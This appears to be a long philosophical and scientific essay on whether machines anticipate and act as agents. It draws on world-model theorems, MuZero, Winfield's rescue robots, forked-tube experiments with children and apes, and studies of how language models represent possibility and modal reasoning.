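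Huckleberry Finn never worked out that the morality he was raised with was wrong, yet Arpaly thinks he deserves credit for protecting Jim. We could also blame the man in the pit for drinking the water himself if he could see a child dying of thirst beside him. Moral agency may therefore require less than full autonomy, though it presumably requires more than a penalty set by an engineer.

Formosa and colleagues suggest that a future machine might have a limited form of moral agency, even without consciousness, if it could identify what matters morally in many unfamiliar situations, weigh conflicting principles and act on the result. They are unsure whether this machine would really be deliberating. They also imagine a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people, but a toaster can do too little to be much of a moral agent.

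### Anticipation and reaction

In *Anticipatory Systems* (1985), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen proposed a definition that applies to the blind corner. An anticipatory system contains a predictive model of itself or its environment, and it changes its present state according to what the model predicts for a later moment. In Rosen's example, a man walking in the woods sees a bear on the path and turns back. He responds to his model's prediction of what would happen if he met the bear, not just to the sight of it. This does not require the future to affect the present, because the prediction exists before he acts.

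By this definition, the predicting robot anticipates and the reactive robot does not. The cached robot is a borderline case, since its stored score predicts a reward but nothing else about the future. The definition also requires the system to act on its prediction. A greenhouse that closes its vents because of its own frost forecast anticipates, but a weather station that forecasts frost and does nothing about it does not. An experimenter could test for this difference by making a system's model forecast frost on a mild evening and checking whether the system does anything differently.

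Mihai Nadin (2018), in *Machine intelligence*, contrasts the "anticipatory nature of the living" with the "reactive nature of the artificial". He complains that a US government research programme called "Anticipatory Intelligence" misuses the word "anticipatory", because the programme aims to give decision makers accurate forecasts of world events. The complaint is fair by Rosen's definition, since a computer that sends somebody a forecast need not change its own behaviour. But it does not apply to a robot that slows down because of what it has predicted.

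Nadin also appeals to proofs by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s that some well-defined problems have no general mechanical solution. For example, no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Nadin says that people, by contrast, understand what they are doing and stop when they have succeeded or cannot succeed, and he infers that they are not algorithmic machines. But the theorem does not prevent a robot from stopping, since an engineer can program it to give up after ten attempts. Nor has anyone shown that people can always determine whether a program will finish.

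It is hard to say what observation would show that a human driver anticipates while the predicting robot only reacts. Both slow down for a child who may not be there and speed up when they learn about the barrier. Nadin could say that the robot is reacting to its model's output, but by the same reasoning the man in the woods is reacting to his thought about the bear. He could instead look for behaviour that no algorithm could produce. But an observer can record only a finite number of situations and responses, and someone could always write a program that reproduces them.

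Nadin would therefore need a different kind of evidence, such as a theory of living things that explains why no machine could work the way they do. Rosen tried to provide such a theory in *Life Itself* (1991), but his earlier definition of anticipation does not depend on that theory. Without one, calling the driver anticipatory and the robot reactive only distinguishes a living thing from a machine.

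### Agency in degrees

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung rates systems along five dimensions instead of asking whether a machine is an agent: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Autonomy includes starting to act without a prompt, and efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. Intentionality means acting for reasons, and Dung thinks a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise them. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has little efficacy but is fully an agent in the other respects.

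Dung defines planning as the ability to make a series of decisions that depend on each other in pursuit of a goal, or to predict far ahead. The further ahead a system can plan, the higher it scores, but to score at all it only has to have learned to do things that are useful because of what they make possible later. If the cached robot had learned to take a slow detour because it led to a faster street, it would be planning in this minimal sense, even though it predicts nothing when it takes the detour.

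The contrast between the cached and predicting robots appears under goal-directedness instead, where Dung gives a higher rating to systems that calculate an action's value from its possible outcomes. So a machine may be reported to "plan" without engaging in prospection when it acts.

In a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton also treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. By expectation they mean assigning expected values to the available actions, as the predicting robot does. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle, has a few of these capacities but cannot plan. An agent built on a language model can do much more. Asked to buy a cinema ticket, it might check what is showing, read reviews, consider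 the user's tastes and buy the ticket, without instructions for each step.

Railton helped develop the theory that people and many animals guide their behaviour by representing possible futures. He and Chai connect this with learning. An agent that acts on an expectation can discover that it was wrong and revise it, so acting is also a way of experimenting. Current language models can support answers to "What if?" questions about new situations, but Chai and Railton call this ability "relatively shallow" and consider it an open question how far it can take AI agents towards genuine counterfactual reasoning.

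Chai and Railton see a further difference between people and AI that bears on moral agency. Human evolution favoured cooperative tendencies and emotions, while a network starts training without any equivalent. Children as young as three or four begin to resist requests from adults that they see as harmful or unfair. Chai and Railton think AI agents will need some of this independence of judgement to be safe, and will have to acquire it partly through practice, because no set of rules could cover every situation.

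### Which disputes evidence could settle

Researchers can investigate many of the facts these arguments depend on. They can test a machine as experimenters tested the rats, by changing the outcome of a familiar action. They can also check whether an agent keeps to its plans, and whether an internal representation of an outcome influences what it does. Proofs that sufficiently capable agents must contain world models would also be relevant. Evidence could also help assess Martela's claim that we must assume AI agents have free will to predict them. One team could predict an agent's next moves from its supposed goals and options, while another used only its program and past behaviour. The teams could then compare their errors in situations that are new to the agent.

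Other disagreements would remain whatever the results, because they are about what commitment, anticipation and choice are. Suppose researchers established that a complex robot slowed down because it represented a child who might be behind the wall, and that it kept to its plans for months. List would have good reason to think the robot had free will, and Formosa and colleagues would have reason to reconsider whether machines can have goals. Keshet could accept every finding and still deny that the child meant anything to the robot. Nadin could still call its behaviour a reaction, and van Inwagen could still ask whether it was able to go fast given its exact state and the laws of nature.

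Argument can still help answer such questions. If a proposed requirement for agency would also exclude people everyone regards as agents, that counts against it. For example, anyone who says that a machine cannot act because others gave it its goals has to explain why the taxi driver, whose goals also come from others, can act. But even if Keshet and Nadin answered every objection of this kind, they would not have shown that the robot fails to predict what may happen or fails to slow down because of it.

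## Mathematical results and robots that predict the effects of their actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Experimenters used a similar test with rats when they made a rat's food unappealing and watched whether it still pressed the lever, to see whether a change in the outcome would change the action.

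In their main example, a mouse on an icy floor can head left or right to look for cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse reaches the side it heads for three times in four and slips to the opposite side otherwise. Heading right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that is an agent and has learned that the ice is worse will now head left.

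Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow of water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat alone isn't an agent either, because if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

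By this definition, the predicting robot at the blind corner is an agent, because it speeds up when it learns about the barrier. The reactive robot is not, because it would keep braking for obstacles even if braking began to speed it up. The cached robot is not an agent once engineers have frozen its scores, although the robot and its training process together are. If it is still learning and sometimes still goes fast, it is an agent, because Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to learn about the ice through repeated trials. A system can therefore be an agent in this sense without predicting a collision.

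### What an agent's choices reveal

Learning by trial and error is slow, and an agent that has to reach many different goals cannot practise each one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must have a world model, in the sense that anyone can calculate an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone. Rodney Brooks had believed that such an agent could do without one.

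The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, never acts at random, and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's success rate may fall below that of the best possible agent by up to a fraction δ, called the failure rate. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

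An example shows how the proof works. A robot has learned to use a worn lift button, which works 30% of the time, and an experimenter wants to discover this figure without watching the button. She gives the robot a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can turn on a green light and then press the button 20 times with at most r successes, or it can turn on a red light and then press 20 times with more than r successes. The robot must therefore bet on one of the two outcomes before it presses the button.

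Red is almost certain to win when r is 0, and green is almost certain to win when r is 19. As r increases, a perfect agent switches from red to green as soon as green becomes the better bet. The probability of at most five successes is about 42%, and the probability of at most six is about 61%, so the robot switches at r = 6. The experimenter sees the switch and estimates that the button works 6 times in 20, or 30% of the time. She can do the same for every other action in every state.

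An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a transition has a probability of 10% and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate of that probability is within 4.5 percentage points when the agent can handle goals of depth 101. At depth 11, the possible error is 14 points, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would have to handle goals of depth 901 to guarantee the same accuracy as the first agent at depth 101. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 for very long sequences.

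The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for rare dangers. If an accident happens one time in a thousand, then at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate could be wrong by almost five times the true probability. The theorem also doesn't cover irreversible harm. Its proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, because the robot must be able to return to the button after every attempt. A child's death violates this assumption, since no sequence of actions can undo it.

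The result also does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not *how* likely. If pressing the button works 30% of the time and pulling the door works 10% of the time, it presses the button, just as it would if the figures were 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that even when an agent is perfect at every goal of this kind, its choices cannot be used to narrow down the value of any single transition probability.

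The behavior of an agent with only one goal also reveals little about its environment. Someone who knew the points for speed and collisions could infer from the cached robot's slowing only that it behaves as if the chance of a child were above 1%. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies the general case, starting from the observation that a policy optimal for one reward does not contain the full information about its environment.

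Richens and colleagues also tried their method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered their environment with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Causes, counterfactuals and incomplete models

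An earlier theorem concerns changes in the environment instead of new goals. For example, a forecaster who predicts storms from a barometer should ignore it if somebody holds the needle still, because the needle does not cause the weather. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that responds optimally to every intervention of a certain kind must have learned which variables affect which, and how strongly. If the agent falls slightly short of the best response, its choices are still enough to recover an approximate causal model, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

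Their proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a forecast. It covers choosing a speed at the blind corner if we count a collision as part of the score, because the robot's speed does not affect whether a child is there. It does not cover planning a delivery route, because each turn changes where the robot will be next. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

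Another extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), removes the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes points out that in an environment where every state looks the same, an agent can do best on the test goals by moving at random after its first choice, and it may reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. The only reasoning it needs is the arithmetic behind that first choice. A world model can therefore be recoverable from an agent whose behaviour hardly resembles planning.

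Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average. He shows that its choices can reveal knowledge of what an intervention would bring about, but that in general they do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose a building has two lifts, each late half the time, and on Tuesday the robot took the left one and it was late. The right one might have been late too if both depend on the same power supply, but it might have been on time if they compete for it. Each lift's probability of being late is the same in either case, so a robot could choose perfectly between them without being able to tell whether the right one would have been on time. Someone who wants to know whether she could have prevented an accident needs this counterfactual knowledge, at least when chance played a part.

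In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that no realistic agent is competent everywhere. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses actions based only on its goal and current state, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent will fail at it more often than that. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which sets a maximum goal depth, but it means that fewer agents satisfy that theorem's assumptions than one might hope. Lu and colleagues therefore check an agent one transition at a time. In their simulations at depth 100, they could guarantee an error of at most 0.67% for the transitions that passed, compared with 5.31% under the earlier bound.

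Lu and colleagues then placed a key and a door in a maze of 625 squares, at points where the agent had passed the check. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at points where it had failed, it often went round in loops. The check requires a good estimate of the true probabilities beforehand, so it suits a test site better than an unfamiliar street. They also show that a false model can fit the behaviour of an agent that performs poorly, so an observer cannot tell from the agent's choices alone which model is right.

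### Searching a learned model

Engineers can also build a world model into a machine deliberately. DeepMind's MuZero, published in full in 2020, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games, although nobody had programmed the rules into its model. Before each move, it simulates possible continuations. For example, it might estimate a 60% chance of winning after move A and 55% after move B. If it then looks further along A and finds a strong reply that lowers the estimate to 30%, the average for A falls and it spends more of its remaining simulations on B. In a board game, it runs several hundred simulations, plays the move it has explored most, and searches again after the opponent replies.

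MuZero uses the predicting robot's method on a larger scale, but it does not learn to predict what the board will look like. Its internal states only have to support predictions of rewards, good moves and who will win. A delivery robot of this design would represent a child behind a wall only to the extent that she affected its score.

Like the robot that rehearses overnight, the Dreamer programs, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, simulate events during training instead of when they choose an action. Dreamer learns a world model from experience, uses it to generate sequences of simulated events, and trains a policy on them. It then acts on that policy without searching. In 2023, the third version collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps, without any human examples. Dreamer 4 also collected diamonds in 2025, after learning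 only from recordings of play.

Newer systems make their predictions in words. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) presents a game-playing agent in which a language model uses the rules it has worked out so far to predict the state and reward that would follow each possible action. The agent then compares these predictions. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) mentions a system called Imagine-then-Plan, which also adjusts how far ahead it looks. *Model What Matters* (October 2026) describes a method that trains a language agent to predict only the results of its actions that matter for later decisions. Prediction is part of this agent's training, as it is for Dreamer, and the agent need not predict anything when it acts.

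The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that language models become much less accurate as they predict further ahead, because their errors compound. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets 20 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time.

An agent can also perform poorly when its model is correct. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model inferred the rules of small simulated environments. In one with four rooms, 40 of the 49 models it produced were exact, yet the agent's return was 0.049, compared with a best possible return of 0.639. The agent had too little computation to plan well and trouble keeping track of where it might be.

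### Winfield's robots

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, used prediction to make a robot protect others. As Robohub's *ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* explains, the robot generates its possible next actions, tests each one in an internal simulation, and rules out any that would be unsafe. Its usual controller then picks from the rest. Winfield extended this from safety to ethics by having the robot also predict what would happen to others and favour the actions that would minimise harm to them.

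Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested the design with small wheeled robots. The A-robot had the internal simulation, while the H-robot stood in for a person and could not detect a hole in its path. When the A-robot predicted that the H-robot was heading for the hole, it left its own route to intercept the H-robot, sometimes putting itself at risk.

Winfield and colleagues then sent two H-robots towards the hole at once. According to *Elektor Magazine*, the A-robot saved one or the other in some runs and occasionally saved both. *New Scientist* reported in 2014 that in 14 of 33 runs, the A-robot went back and forth between them until both had fallen in.

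This dithering illustrates Bratman's point that a plan is useful only if the planner sticks to it. The A-robot could predict that either H-robot would fall, and it had time to reach one of them, but it did not commit to a choice. Whenever a small movement made the other rescue look slightly better, it turned round. Better predictions might not have helped, because the two rescues were about equally good.

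Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, calls the A-robot "minimally ethical" but does not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, he adds that the robot's ethics are consequentialist, meaning it judges actions by their results. Engineers can estimate those results with a simulation, but he finds it much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. He told Elektor Magazine that his robots, unlike adult humans, cannot choose whether to behave ethically because they are "hard-wired to behave in the way they do".

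List could object that people are physical systems too, but a later experiment gives another reason to doubt that the A-robot acts for moral reasons. A similar robot watched a person choose between two buttons and waved its arms when it predicted that she would press the wrong one. The experimenters changed a single line of code to make it compete with her, then changed that line again to make it aggressive. In all three versions, the robot predicted what she would do. Prediction lets a robot represent a harm that has not happened, but whether the robot prevents or causes that harm depends on how it evaluates the prediction.

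There is little other evidence of this kind. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project, by Anderson and Anderson, that had given a robot moral principles. Most work on ethical robots had been theoretical or done in simulation.

### Models without deliberation, and consequences too distant to compute

Winfield's A-robot certainly uses its predictions, because its designers built it to. The theorems cannot establish this about any agent. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove that an agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous book could list the right action for every goal and every history of events. An experimenter could recover the probability for the lift button from this book, just as she did from the robot, even though the book does not deliberate.

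No real agent could store such a book, since the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their depth. A system that handles many of them must therefore work out at least some of its answers from something more compact, and a world model is a natural candidate. But the proof relies on a fairly small set of goals, and a system could have learned the right responses to those one by one. Researchers can find out whether an agent uses a model only by changing something inside the agent and observing how it behaves, as they have done with networks that seem to look ahead although nobody built them to search.

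An agent gains no new evidence by using its world model. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that decisions based on a world model's predictions can never be better than the best decision the model's inputs already support, however many predictions it makes. If a robot approaching a blind corner simulates a child running out a thousand times, that does not make it more likely that a child is there. The simulations can only help the robot work out what follows from the information it has.

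A robot may take too long to compare the effects of every sequence of actions open to it. If it can choose among 10 actions at each step, it has a million sequences to compare over six steps and a trillion over twelve. At a thousandth of a second per sequence, six steps would take about 17 minutes and twelve would take about 32 years. Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, studies such limits using computational complexity theory, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. He compares moral strategies based on rules with those based on outcomes, and argues that moral machines face a trade-off between finding the best action and finding one efficiently.

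MuZero makes this trade-off by exploring only the most promising moves, so it may miss the best one. A rule such as "slow down at every corner" takes almost no computation, but a robot that follows it will also slow down beside the barrier. A rule such as "never do anything that will injure someone" saves much less computation, because a robot has to predict injuries to obey it.

Stenseke thinks limits on computation can also inform research on human morality. Nobody can trace all the effects of an action, so if moral agency required this, no person would be a moral agent. For example, a driver who brakes before a bend has considered that a child might be behind the wall, but she has not worked out how arriving four seconds later at the next junction will change whom she meets there.

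## Experiments on representing possibilities in children, apes and language models

An engineer can read a robot's program to find out whether it compares several outcomes, but psychologists studying a two-year-old have to infer this from behavior. They need a task in which someone who considers two outcomes acts differently from someone who considers only one. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf created such a task using a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a ball in at the top, and it falls out of either the left or the right exit. Nobody watching can tell which it will be, but a child who holds a hand under each exit will always catch the ball.

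Redshaw and Suddendorf tested whether 90 children aged two to four and eight apes (three chimpanzees and five orangutans) would cover both exits to catch a dropped reward that could fall from either one. On the first drop, none of the youngest children covered both exits, while most of the four-year-olds did. The apes usually covered only one.

The first drop matters most because a child can learn during the later ones. Covering one exit catches about half the balls and covering both catches all of them, so a child could get into the habit of using both hands without thinking about where the next ball might go. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* found that elephants did about as well on the task as two-year-olds. It also reports that some two-year-olds learn to cover both exits over several drops, though some of them later go back to covering one.

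### Disputes about the forked tube

A child might cover only one exit for reasons unrelated to possibilities, such as difficulty using both hands at once. *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018) argues that researchers need to test the task's reliability before drawing conclusions from such failures. One way to do this is with the "double tube" described in *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare*, two separate tubes fixed side by side. The experimenter drops a ball down each tube at the same moment. The best action is still to cover both exits, but the child only has to expect two events that will both happen.

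In Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020), three-year-olds tended to cover both exits when a ball was certain to come out of each, but only one when they could not know which exit the ball would come out of. So they could use both hands, but something about the uncertainty stopped them. The study found no evidence that spider monkeys, capuchins or baboons prepare for two mutually exclusive outcomes.

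Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) argue instead that three-year-olds fail mainly because they have trouble representing the possible plans, not the possible events. When there are two balls, each hand has one to catch, but when there is only one, the child has to put out a hand that will catch nothing. She may not think of this even if she understands that the ball could go either way. If this explanation is right, the forked tube task underestimates what young children know about possibilities.

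The result for chimpanzees is also in dispute. In 2023 Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported an experiment in which 15 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda each had to protect two pieces of food from a human competitor. Each piece lay on a platform that could tilt, and the human dropped a stone through a tube to tip one platform towards himself. The stone could hit only one of the platforms when the tube was straight, but either one when it was forked. The chimpanzees held both platforms steady more often when the tube was forked, which suggests that they were preparing for both outcomes.

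Engelmann and colleagues had criticised the original task because covering two exits does not come naturally to chimpanzees. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, a 2024 comment by the designers of the forked tube, replies that this cannot fully explain their results. Of the 14 apes and monkeys in their experiments, five covered both exits without training or demonstration. But each of the five then went back to covering one, which an animal that understood why covering both worked would have had no reason to do.

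Success on these tasks is also ambiguous. A chimpanzee might hold both platforms because it expects the stone to hit both, or because a forked tube makes both look dangerous. A child might likewise succeed because they expect two balls. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter would have to show that the subject knows only one of the outcomes can happen, perhaps by checking whether it stops guarding the second platform once the stone has hit the first.

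### Guessing an outcome and marking it as possible

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed in 2020 that young children cover one exit because they guess. On their account, a two-year-old imagines the ball coming out on the left and assumes that this will happen. If the ball comes out on the right, she revises her guess. At around four, children become able to mark an outcome as merely possible, and can then keep in mind a second outcome that excludes the first.

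Suppose an experimenter hides one coin in cup A and another in either cup B or cup C. A child may open one cup and keep what she finds. If she represents both B and C as possible locations for the second coin, she will choose A, which is certain to contain a coin. If she instead guesses one location, say B, then A and B will look equally good to her, and she will choose A only about half the time, even though she knows it contains a coin.

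Guessing can be mistaken for logical reasoning. If a prize is in one of two places and the first is empty, it must be in the second. Infants seem to expect this, but in a separate paper on reasoning in chimpanzees, Engelmann and colleagues note that the infants might have imagined the prize in one place and revised the guess when it proved wrong. The paper cites evidence that children don't reliably reason from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" until about age four, when most children also cover both exits of the tube.

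A driver who guessed whether a child was behind each blind corner would be dangerous. Suppose she passes a hundred corners, ten of which hide a child, and guesses "child" at ten of them at random. She would slow down at those ten, but on average only one would have a child behind it, so she would drive fast past the other nine children.

### Unlikely sentences and impossible ones

Researchers usually test language models with sentences instead of tubes. Multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to successive tokens yields the probability of a whole sentence:

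P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Because these probabilities are tiny, researchers often use *surprisal*, which is −log P. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. If a model has learned what can happen, one might expect it to assign higher surprisal to sentences about impossible events than to sentences about possible ones.

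To test whether a language model grasps what is possible, it is better to compare an unlikely event with an impossible one than an ordinary event with an impossible one. A model could pass the second test just by favouring whatever is typical. In an example from an older psychology experiment, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with something. Clothes would be the obvious choice. Leaves would be odd but would work, and water would not. A model that understands the situation should prefer leaves to water.

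In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can tell possible events from impossible ones. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, and varied whether that word was related in meaning to the rest of the sentence. One pair was "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". An explorer could conceivably issue a parking ticket and a brake could not, but "brake" is more closely related to "car". A model answers correctly if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

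The table shows the lowest and highest scores among 40 models on 154 pairs of English sentences. The examples complete the sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …".

| Possible word | Impossible word | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95.5–100% |
| patient (unlikely, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87.1–98.7% |
| guest (unlikely, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68.4–84.5% |
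| patient (unlikely, related) | medication (related) | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest (unlikely, unrelated) | medication (related) | 16.8–42.6% |

In the last row, every model preferred the impossible sentence in more than half of the pairs. Random guessing would score about half, so scores this low mean the models were following some other cue. The most likely cue is relatedness, since medication is related to cures and diseases and a guest is not. Pairs in Mandarin produced a similar pattern.

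Larger models did no better. Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia family of models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), at different points in training. Before training, the largest model scored 44% on doctor against stamp and 46% on guest against medication, close to guessing. By the end, it scored 100% on the first comparison and 29% on the second. It had learned which words belong together, which raised its score on the first comparison and lowered it on the second.

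The study covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a person or animal can do. The models were also fairly small, and none had been fine-tuned as assistants. Michaelov and colleagues chose such models to study what they use in prediction, rather than whether they can answer questions. An assistant might still correctly answer that brakes cannot issue parking tickets.

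A more basic problem with the measure is also that a sentence's probability estimates how likely the text is, which differs from how likely the event is. People rarely write that they breathed all morning, though everyone does, and they often write about dragons, which don't exist. So a model could correctly assign a high probability to the word "brake" in a text about cars while its network also contains information that the resulting sentence describes something impossible.

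### Shades of impossibility

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish the impossible from the inconceivable. Baking a cake inside a freezer is impossible, but we can imagine it working under different physical laws, whereas baking a cake inside a sigh makes no sense in any world. They wrote 70 sets of phrases, each with a probable (oven), improbable (air fryer), impossible (freezer) and inconceivable (sigh) version, and asked 149 people to sort them.

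People's answers agreed with the intended category for 96% of the probable phrases, 55% of the improbable, 63% of the impossible and 83% of the inconceivable. Most mistakes fell in a neighbouring category. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100. The impossible events averaged 5.0 and the inconceivable ones 4.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. People can therefore tell the two categories apart, but apparently not by judging one less likely than the other.

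Hu and colleagues then measured the surprisal of the same phrases in five neural language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In every model, average surprisal rose from the probable phrases to the improbable, then the impossible, then the inconceivable. Word counts do not explain this order, since the inconceivable endings were more common than the other endings in a large collection of text, and a program that estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in that collection could not separate the four categories.

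The language model OLMo learned to distinguish the impossible from the inconceivable earlier in its training than the improbable from the impossible. Preschool children also find the second distinction hard, and often say that unusual events, such as growing a beard down to one's toes, could not happen. This similarity does not establish that children and networks learn about possibility in the same way, since a distinction may simply take longer to learn when the difference is smaller.

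These results look more favourable than those of Michaelov and colleagues, partly because Hu and colleagues did not set out to make the impossible endings more closely related to the context than the possible ones. They also compared averages, which can differ even if a model gets many individual pairs wrong.

### Categories inside the network

A model's output probabilities depend on much besides possibility, so Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the categories in its internal activity. Each layer of a network represents a sentence as a long list of numbers. For each pair of sentences from *Shades of Zero*, Lepori and colleagues recorded the lists at the final full stop and subtracted one from the other. They then averaged the differences to get a direction in the network's activity that runs, for example, from impossible to probable.

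Suppose each list had only two numbers. The sentence about baking a cake in an oven gives (3, 1) and the one about baking it in a freezer gives (1, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). The network then processes two new sentences, one about someone cleaning a car, which gives (2, 0), and one about someone cleaning a cloud, which gives (1, 1). We multiply each number by the matching number in the difference and add the results, which gives 2 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 4 for the car and 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 for the cloud. The car sentence scores higher, so the method correctly classifies it as more probable.

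In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions classified sentences from other studies at least as accurately as sentence probabilities did, and often much more accurately. They also worked for kinds of impossibility that the original pairs did not include, such as a person being born with wings. The results were mixed in smaller models.

The directions also matched people's uncertainty. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible. In an earlier study, everyone had said that a person could stay awake for five hours, 53% had said so of five days, and 5% of five years. The predictions based on the activity of the language model Gemma 2 9B were 94%, 67% and 25%. Those based on the probabilities the same model gave to the sentences were 59%, 63% and 60%, nearly the same for all three durations.

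Lepori and colleagues also tested the English sentences on which Michaelov and colleagues had found such low scores. They class these sentences as inconceivable rather than impossible, because only something animate can discover a cure or issue a ticket. Sentence probabilities were again "systematically misled", but directions inside the network reliably distinguished the pairs. The two studies can both be right, because a network may contain the information that a brake cannot issue a ticket and still give "brake" the higher probability when relatedness and word frequency also affect its prediction.

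However, a network might contain this information without using it, just as an agent might contain a world model without planning with it. To test whether the information affects what models write, Lepori and colleagues added the directions to the activity of two models as they generated text. One model normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon", but when they pushed its activity towards the impossible, its continuations included "song" and "video game". The method did not always work. After a push towards the inconceivable, the other model still wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat.

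On average, the continuations were more surprising when the models were pushed toward the impossible than toward the improbable, and most surprising when they were pushed toward the inconceivable. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They compared the pushed models only with unmodified ones. A push in an arbitrary direction might also have produced strange text, though it would be less likely to produce the three effects in the expected order.

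### Reasoning with "might" and "must"

Telling a possible event from an impossible one means judging each event by itself, but at the forked tube a child also has to understand how two possibilities relate. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether 29 models could understand such relations when they were expressed in words. They asked the models whether one sentence follows from others, using several patterns of inference with "if", "might" and "must".

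One of their examples concerns lost keys. The keys might be upstairs, and they might be downstairs. Does it follow that they might be both upstairs and downstairs? Philosophers usually explain such words in terms of the possibilities that a person's information leaves open. "Might" means that something is true in at least one of them, and "must" means that it is true in all of them. Here there are two:

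1. The keys are upstairs.
2. The keys are downstairs.

The first possibility makes "they might be upstairs" true, and the second makes "they might be downstairs" true. But neither possibility puts the keys in both places, so the conclusion is false. The same list shows that the keys must be upstairs or downstairs, but they don't have to be upstairs and they don't have to be downstairs. Almost all the models, including the best ones, made both mistakes. Someone who reasoned this way about the tube would conclude that the ball might come out of both exits at once.

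The models also contradicted themselves. Suppose you don't know whether the dog Fido is inside or in the garden. You could still say that either he is inside or he must be in the garden, and that it's not the case that he must be in the garden, since he might be inside. It doesn't follow that he *is* inside, but many models said it did. When the second premise was instead "Fido might not be in the garden", many of the same models correctly rejected the conclusion. Yet they also agreed that if he might not be in the garden, then it's not the case that he must be. Anyone who accepts this and the first argument also has to accept the second.

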